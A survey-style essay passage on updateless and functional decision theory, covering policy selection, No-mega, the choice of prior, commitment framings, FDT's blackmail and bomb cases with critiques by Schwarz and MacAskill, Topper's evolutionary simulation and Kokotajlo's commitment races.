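In February 2010 Dai published a correction to the first version of UDT, which could fail when an agent had to coordinate with copies of itself. Suppose two identical agents receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must return A or B. They win only if their outputs differ. The agent that receives 1 wants to return the opposite of whatever its twin returns on 2, but its twin is in the same position. Knowing that they run the same code doesn't help, because it suggests, if anything, that they will give the same answer.

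Dai's solution was to choose a policy, a full plan that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule, UDT1.1, precisely. For each policy *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented *f*. It finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value and then returns *f*\*(X). The agent's observations play no part until this last step, when it looks up what the best policy prescribes for X.

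In the game with the twins, two of the four policies win: A on 1 and B on 2, or B on 1 and A on 2. Because the twins run the same code, they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy, and each then carries out its part of that policy.

A defender of the first version can reply that the right mathematical intuition would also have solved the problem, since an agent that was somehow sure its twin would return B on 2 would return A on 1. But this reply assumes an intuition that already contains the solution, without explaining how the agents could reach it. Choosing policies does explain it, but requires a lot of computation, since an agent with two possible outputs and thirty possible inputs already has more than a billion policies to compare.

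*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* counts policy selection as one of two recent insights that point to promising research. Policy selection is very similar to Meacham's rule, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. So, like his rule, it leaves open which initial beliefs the agent should use.

### No-mega

Another of Nesov's readers turned the game around. No-mega, who is as honest as Omega, offers no choice and asks for nothing. It predicts whether a person who had never met No-mega would pay Omega, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse. Now suppose the agent has a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega will emerge and play the usual game. Before opening the box, the agent can expect:

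- If it would pay Omega: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- If it would refuse: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better only when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. (A calculation in the same discussion gives 9/29, about 0.31, because it enters the $100 payment as $1,000.)

This example refutes the idea that UDT always recommends paying, but it does not refute UDT, because an updateless agent would do the same calculation and pay or refuse depending on *p*. As with Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, the more profitable disposition depends on who is likely to be making the predictions. UDT's defenders also cannot dismiss No-mega as unfair. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines fair problems for an updateless theory as those where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives, and No-mega meets that standard as well as Omega does.

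The argument that *p* must be tiny because the agent has met Omega and not No-mega relies on an observation, but the theory requires the agent to judge its policy without its observations. If the agent may take Omega's appearance into account, it needs a reason not to do the same with the result of the toss, which would lead it to refuse. If it ignores both, and has no more reason to expect Omega than No-mega, *p* is 0.5. Paying is then worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so it refuses again. It pays only if it takes Omega's appearance into account but ignores the result of the toss.

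Some of Nesov's readers replied that there might equally be a being who secretly rewards people for paying, and that this being would cancel out No-mega, leaving only Omega's offer. That may well be sensible, but it is an assumption about the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and UDT's formulas take the prior as given.

### Which state of knowledge should the agent judge from?

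For an AI, one candidate for the prior is what its designer knew. A commenter on Dai's 2009 essay suggested that an agent given input X should return whatever its creator would have written for X in a giant table of ideal responses. A creator who did not know how the coin would land would have written "give $100". The proposal settles which date the prior should come from, but an agent designed by someone with foolish beliefs would keep acting on them however much it learned.

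The difficulty is worse if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a very large number is prime. Whoever chooses the policy must not know the answer, or paying won't look worthwhile, but must know enough mathematics to understand the game. In the discussion of his 2018 post, Demski asks how many shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use before it settles on a policy. If it uses too many, it will work out the answer and refuse to pay, but its policy may be terrible if it uses too few, and he sees no clear line between the two. A commenter gives an extreme case in which Omega asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. Hardly anyone would want an agent that knew so little arithmetic that it considered this a reasonable gamble.

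By 2023 Dai himself had become unsure whether UDT was on the right track, as he writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He says it is unclear how to make an agent updateless about logic. The theory also assumes that the agent can read its own source code, which humans cannot do. Dai thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest in UDT if its supporters had presented it as a source of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance.

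Another puzzle on his list concerns "indexical" values, which are preferences about oneself in particular. UDT's utility function ranges over whole histories of programs, so it cannot express a special concern for *this* version of the agent, which people seem to have. How much this matters depends on the stakes. If Omega's prize were $101 instead of $10,000, the expected gain from paying, calculated before the toss, would be 50 cents, and an updateless agent would still pay. A person who cared 2% less about the self who saw heads than about the self who saw tails would refuse. At Nesov's original stakes, the difference in concern would have to be about 99% for the person to refuse.

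Not everyone agrees that updating is what the agent should give up. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) considers rules for updating on one's own existence, which other writers reject partly because they work badly with EDT. The essay argues that these rules have independent support as rules of belief, and that what a person believes should not depend on which decision theory they use. Someone who accepts this can still adopt an updateless policy, but they will need a practical reason to act on probabilities they no longer hold.

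The agent's own stability may provide such reasons. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski studies which properties an agent would preserve if it were free to modify itself, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. An agent that judges every change by its original prior has an obvious reason to keep doing so. But the same is true of an agent with a bad prior, so a designer cannot use stability to decide which prior to choose.

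### Is it just another form of commitment?

According to LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory*, a UDT agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. Readers of UDT disagree about whether the agent needs to have made any commitment.

On one view, UDT is justified entirely by self-modification. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging tomorrow would rewrite itself today so that it would pay, and UDT describes the result. A LessWrong contributor who defended this view in 2010 accepted that it had a limit. Suppose the toss happened a million years ago, and the opposite result would have led Omega to make the sky green. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to become the sort of agent that pays in this game, and on this view nobody should pay.

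The same writer later gave this up, mainly because of cases where updating leads to absurd choices. In one of them, Omega wakes a captive in 2100 and hands him a button that only causes him terrible pain. He gets the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that he would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that he would not. An agent that updates on having the button, and treats its own choice as evidence, will press it, because pressing makes it nearly certain that humanity flourished. But humanity's fate didn't depend on the captive. An updateless agent sees that a policy of pressing only adds pain, so it doesn't press. This is a good argument against one way of updating, but a CDT agent wouldn't press the button either, and it still wouldn't pay Omega.

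An agent might also pay for reasons that don't involve commitment, and these reasons apply in different cases. An agent that cares about what happens in worlds its observations have ruled out would pay even in the blue-sky game. Another agent might suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make the prediction, in which case paying could earn the real agent $10,000. That reason disappears if Omega can predict without simulating anyone. It also fits awkwardly with Omega's honesty, since Omega would be telling a simulated agent that the coin had come up tails when it hadn't.

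The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which LessWrong credits to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it, is meant to support caring about other possible outcomes. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updateless agent gains $9,900 either way, while an agent that considers only the side it sees gets nothing. But the updateless agent profits here in the actual world, so its success is weak evidence about Nesov's game, where an agent that pays on tails gets nothing back. An EDT agent could also pay in this version while still updating, by treating its choice on one side as evidence of what it would have done on the other.

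In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (online by July 2026), Schmied tries to reconcile the two sides by inviting readers to make a single "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Anyone who has made it pays Omega out of loyalty to a past self. They can still believe that CDT or EDT is right about which choice is rational, and consider their payment irrational but worth having committed to. This also weakens Nesov's stipulation, which rules out a prior contract about this particular game. A general resolution made years before the toss would cover the game even if the person had never heard of it.

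In the discussion of the essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly separates the question of which act is rational from the question of which decision algorithm is rational. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the answers can differ. He compares this to the conflict between utilitarians who judge single acts and those who judge general rules. Defenders of UDT have a reason to resist this division, since they want a theory on which an agent can always do what is rational.

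Yudkowsky objects that a CDT agent who makes the great commitment becomes the agent with a cut-off date, which still loses to predictors who gathered their information earlier. Schmied answers that nobody has predicted people closely enough for this to matter in practice. Another reader points out that such a commitment only makes people updateless about what they learn afterwards, so it gives them no reason to pay in the blue-sky game, or in any mugging based on something they already knew when they committed.

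Schmied doesn't think his framing succeeds, because he believes nobody can justify these choices without taking a position on what exists. When he argued this in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai replied that his own first essay on UDT had been explicit about its metaphysical assumptions. That essay proposes, as a default for decision theory, that every mathematically possible structure might exist or might matter to the agent directly. An agent with those preferences doesn't need loyalty to a past self as a reason to pay. It pays because it cares how the program runs when the coin lands the other way. Dai's argument gives an agent who doesn't care about that no reason to pay.

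## Do agents that act as if committed do better?

Dai's agent pays Omega because it cares about a world that its observations have ruled out. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more practical reason to act as if one had made a commitment, which is that agents who do so end up better off. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

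### What depends on a decision

FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, provided it works, although neither affects the other. The calculators may both be pink, but that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other's colour.

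Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so she and the agent are like the two calculators. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines its decision function returning "two boxes" in the predictor's model, which would leave box B empty, so it takes one box. In the world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. The agent imagines the same risk of cancer whatever it does, so it smokes.

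The formal version uses an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Writing do(X = *a*) means setting a variable X to *a* in the agent's model of the world and recalculating only what depends on X. If V is the value of the outcome and *x* is what the agent has observed, then

- CDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), Observation = *x*)
- FDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

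where F(*x*) is the output of the agent's own decision function given *x*. A CDT agent discards the worlds that conflict with *x*. An FDT agent, like Dai's, uses *x* only to identify which output it is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as the revised UDT does, but set it aside because it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

FDT also differs from EDT, although both take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose termites would do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. An honest predictor knows whether the house has them, and sends a letter to ask for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house is infested and the agent won't. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. FDT and CDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether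 the house has termites. EDT agents have termites as often as the others, and lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound.

### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

The most controversial test is the version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is made of glass. An FDT agent that sees box B is full still leaves the $1,000. It reasons that if its function returned "take both", it would very probably be looking at an empty box, so it weighs its options just as it would have before the game. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the traveller should pay, and they defend the choice with three arguments.

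According to the argument from precommitment, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew about the game in advance. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, the argument goes, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. An agent that does this needs no advance notice and spends no resources on binding itself.

The argument from the value of information starts from a common principle in economics, that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent violates this principle because it would pay not to see into box B. Blindfolded, it would face the original problem and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, assuming the predictor allowed for the blindfold. An FDT agent expects $10 more with the glass box than with the opaque one. But a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold, so this argument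 counts only against EDT.

According to the argument from utility, FDT agents should leave the $1,000 because they almost always find the box full, while the others almost always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments are forceful because of this one, and that they would endorse binding and blindfolds if agents needed them to get more utility. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children.

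The argument from precommitment needs this support. A country may be right to commit to retaliating against an attack, because the commitment may prevent the attack, but it doesn't follow that retaliating is right once deterrence has failed. Causal theorists likewise distinguish between becoming an agent that will leave the $1,000 and leaving it. To get from endorsing the commitment to endorsing the act, we have to judge an act by the results of being the sort of agent that does it, which causal theorists reject.

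MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say clearly whether they are judging acts, agents or decision procedures. He would judge each by its own expected effects, so it can be right to be a cooperative person but wrong to cooperate on a particular occasion. He says the theory he would want the daughter to follow depends on the circumstances. If he could see what was in her opaque box and she couldn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

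### Mechanical blackmail

Acting as if committed is harder to defend when it leads to a large loss. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has written a program that would publish a secret, doing $1,000,000 of damage to the agent and the same to herself. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

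CDT and EDT agents pay when the demand arrives, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its function returned "refuse" on receiving a demand. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, no demand would come, so it refuses. Now suppose that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability *e*:

- An agent that would pay always gets the demand and loses $1,000.
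- An agent that would refuse loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average.

The FDT agent refuses only if the error rate *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of 0.09%, where a refuser loses $900 on average. They then write that the agent would pay at 0.011%, but they evidently mean 0.11%, since refusing would cost an average of only $110 at the first rate and $1,100 at the second.

At an error rate of 0.09%, being a refuser is worth only $100 on average. Over 10,000 encounters, a refuser saves $1,000 in 9,991 of them and loses an extra $999,000 in each of the other nine. In those nine, the FDT agent has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, but still lets the program run. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence because they think the kind of agent that does this does better overall.

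### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he calls such advice "insane". He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. He says this person should obviously pay, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

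One of Schwarz's readers objected that an FDT agent would often pay such a small sum. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses only when the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and his example requires only that possibility. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

More broadly, Schwarz distinguishes two ways to measure which agents do better. If we compare agents in the same situation, once they have received the demand or seen the full box, CDT agents get more. If we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation, FDT agents often do better, and Schwarz allows that this may hold for purely selfish agents in a world like ours. He prefers to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but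 says he cannot prove that this is the better test.

CDT does not clearly win even by Schwarz's measure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Death in Damascus story, Death has perfectly predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent turns the coin down because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice. It therefore acts as if it already had at least a 50% chance of survival, although it believes it is doomed. The loss comes entirely after the prediction. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

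He also offers a case, Procreation, in which FDT agents seem to do worse by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, while a CDT agent in his place remains childless and happy.

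Some of Schwarz's readers thought the comparison unfair, because the son's existence depends on FDT's advice and not on CDT's. A childless son who follows CDT does benefit from his father having followed FDT, since a father who followed CDT would have stayed childless too. But the son already exists, and it is hard to see what he gains by having children. Schwarz's example is therefore a serious problem for the claim that FDT agents always do at least as well as CDT agents.

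Schwarz would rather protect agents from blackmail by changing what they want. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. In the mechanical case, the agent would have to value its pride at more than $999,000. Evolution plausibly made people hard to exploit in this way, but the approach is less flexible than FDT, because the proud agent refuses even when the blackmailer makes so many mistakes that paying would be the better policy. The proud agent also still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because such situations practically never arise.

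### The bomb

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

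FDT recommends Left. An agent that would take Right always loses $100, while an agent that would take Left burns only if the predictor errs. Left therefore has the higher expected value unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic requirement that an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Demski replied that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge policies by the probabilities that held at the start. On that view, almost nobody who would take Left ever sees the bomb. This defence is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who sees the bomb and thinks those probabilities are out of date.

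Heighn (2025), in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, denies that the agent knows it will burn. The simulated agent sees the same bomb and the same note, so nobody who sees them can tell whether they are the simulation. If they are, taking Left leads to an empty box and saves the real agent $100. Heighn compares this to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss, with a box that holds $10,000 on heads and a $100 fine on tails. It makes sense to take the box. Asking what to do if the coin came up tails makes no sense, because the person in the room cannot tell how it landed.

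One of Heighn's readers pointed out that the predictor could have studied the agent's brain without simulating it. FDT would still seem to recommend Left, but the agent would have little reason to think it was a simulation. Even if the predictor did use a simulation, someone who cares only about their own survival could take Right, reasoning that Left is harmless if they are simulated and fatal if they are real. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* rejects this reasoning on the grounds that when an algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which one is really you. The case for FDT here depends on that claim about personal identity only if it relies on Heighn's defence.

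Other readers objected to the note. An agent who can respond to it could do the opposite of whatever it predicts, and no predictor could leave honest notes for such an agent and still be right almost every time. The problem is therefore incomplete until it specifies when the predictor leaves notes and whether they are true. One reader calculated that FDT would recommend Right under most assumptions about these details. But MacAskill can restore his case by stipulating that the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, so that FDT recommends Left again.

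### What if a function had a different output?

These verdicts all depend on what would follow if FDT's function returned something it doesn't. If it returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, that result is as necessary as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT returned "two boxes", it would follow both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems would change if its answer to this one were different.

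Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. The comparison is imperfect, because a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, while their FDT agent is almost certain that it will take one box. Their formula takes as given a diagram of everything that depends on the function. They say that how to derive such a diagram from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, also relies on subjunctive dependence.

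Without a method for drawing the diagram, it is unclear what FDT recommends even in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision function, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how she makes her prediction. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the problem arises whenever the predictor's model is not an exact copy of the agent, because there is then no fact about what the model would have returned if the agent's function had returned something else.

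One reader of that essay suggested treating two programs as relevantly the same if assuming an output for one lets you work out the output of the other. This test works well for one of MacAskill's examples, a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours would not. It is less helpful when the predictor has only a rough model of the agent, as all human predictors do.

### An evolutionary test

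Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, used a simulation to test which agents do better. He started with 10,000 agents, divided equally between CDT agents, FDT agents and agents that always cooperate, and paired them at random for one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Two agents that cooperated got 7 each, and two that defected got 4 each. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with the odds favouring high scorers, and 0.1% switched to a random type.

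CDT agents always defected. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population. When Topper reduced the signal's accuracy to 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy. They also took over from a large CDT majority, but only if mutation kept adding new FDT agents.

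Topper also had 3,000 agents play the Newcomb game with a glass box, for prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, against a predictor with 99% accuracy. FDT agents quickly took over. His formulas imply that an agent who leaves the smaller prize wins more on average whenever the accuracy is above about 53%. When he chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs.

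These results follow largely from the set-up. Topper assumes that agents can partly read each other's type, that FDT agents know how accurate the signal is, and that two FDT agents that receive the same signal will make the same choice. The simulation includes no type that imitates the FDT signal and then defects, though such a type would exploit FDT agents. Agents that simply cooperated with anyone who appeared to be of their own type would have scored just as well, so the simulation is evidence for that disposition rather than for the reasoning behind it. It also scores agents by their average over all the situations they get into, the measure Schwarz rejects as a test of rationality.

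### Commitment races

Refusing works in the mechanical case because the blackmailer studies the agent's policy and adapts to it. If she had instead committed to starting the program whatever she predicted, refusing would cost $1,000,000 and prevent nothing. An FDT agent that knew this would pay. Each side therefore wants the other to adapt to its policy.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents in this position may rush to commit. If two agents have to agree on how to divide $10 and one visibly commits to taking $9, the other must choose between $1 and nothing. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, before learning what the other has done. If both commit to taking $9, they both get nothing.

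An agent that commits early does so while it knows little, and may bind itself to something disastrous. Kokotajlo thinks adopting an updateless theory does not avoid this, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and writes that he is now glad he was unable to bind himself.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that look only at the consequences of their present options and ignore how those options came about, for instance through someone else's malice. An agent that rejects unfair divisions on principle, even when accepting would leave it better off, gives others less reason to race to commit first. One critic of the essay expected intelligent agents to find such a solution, and doubted that the agent that had thought least should come away with $9. Kokotajlo largely agreed, since his definition excludes such agents. But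 the principle deters only those who learn of it before they commit, and two agents with different ideas of fairness could still end up with nothing. Under a later proposal, every commitment would take effect only after a fixed delay, during which the agent making it could see what others had committed to and withdraw. The proposal's author expected the delay to create new races.
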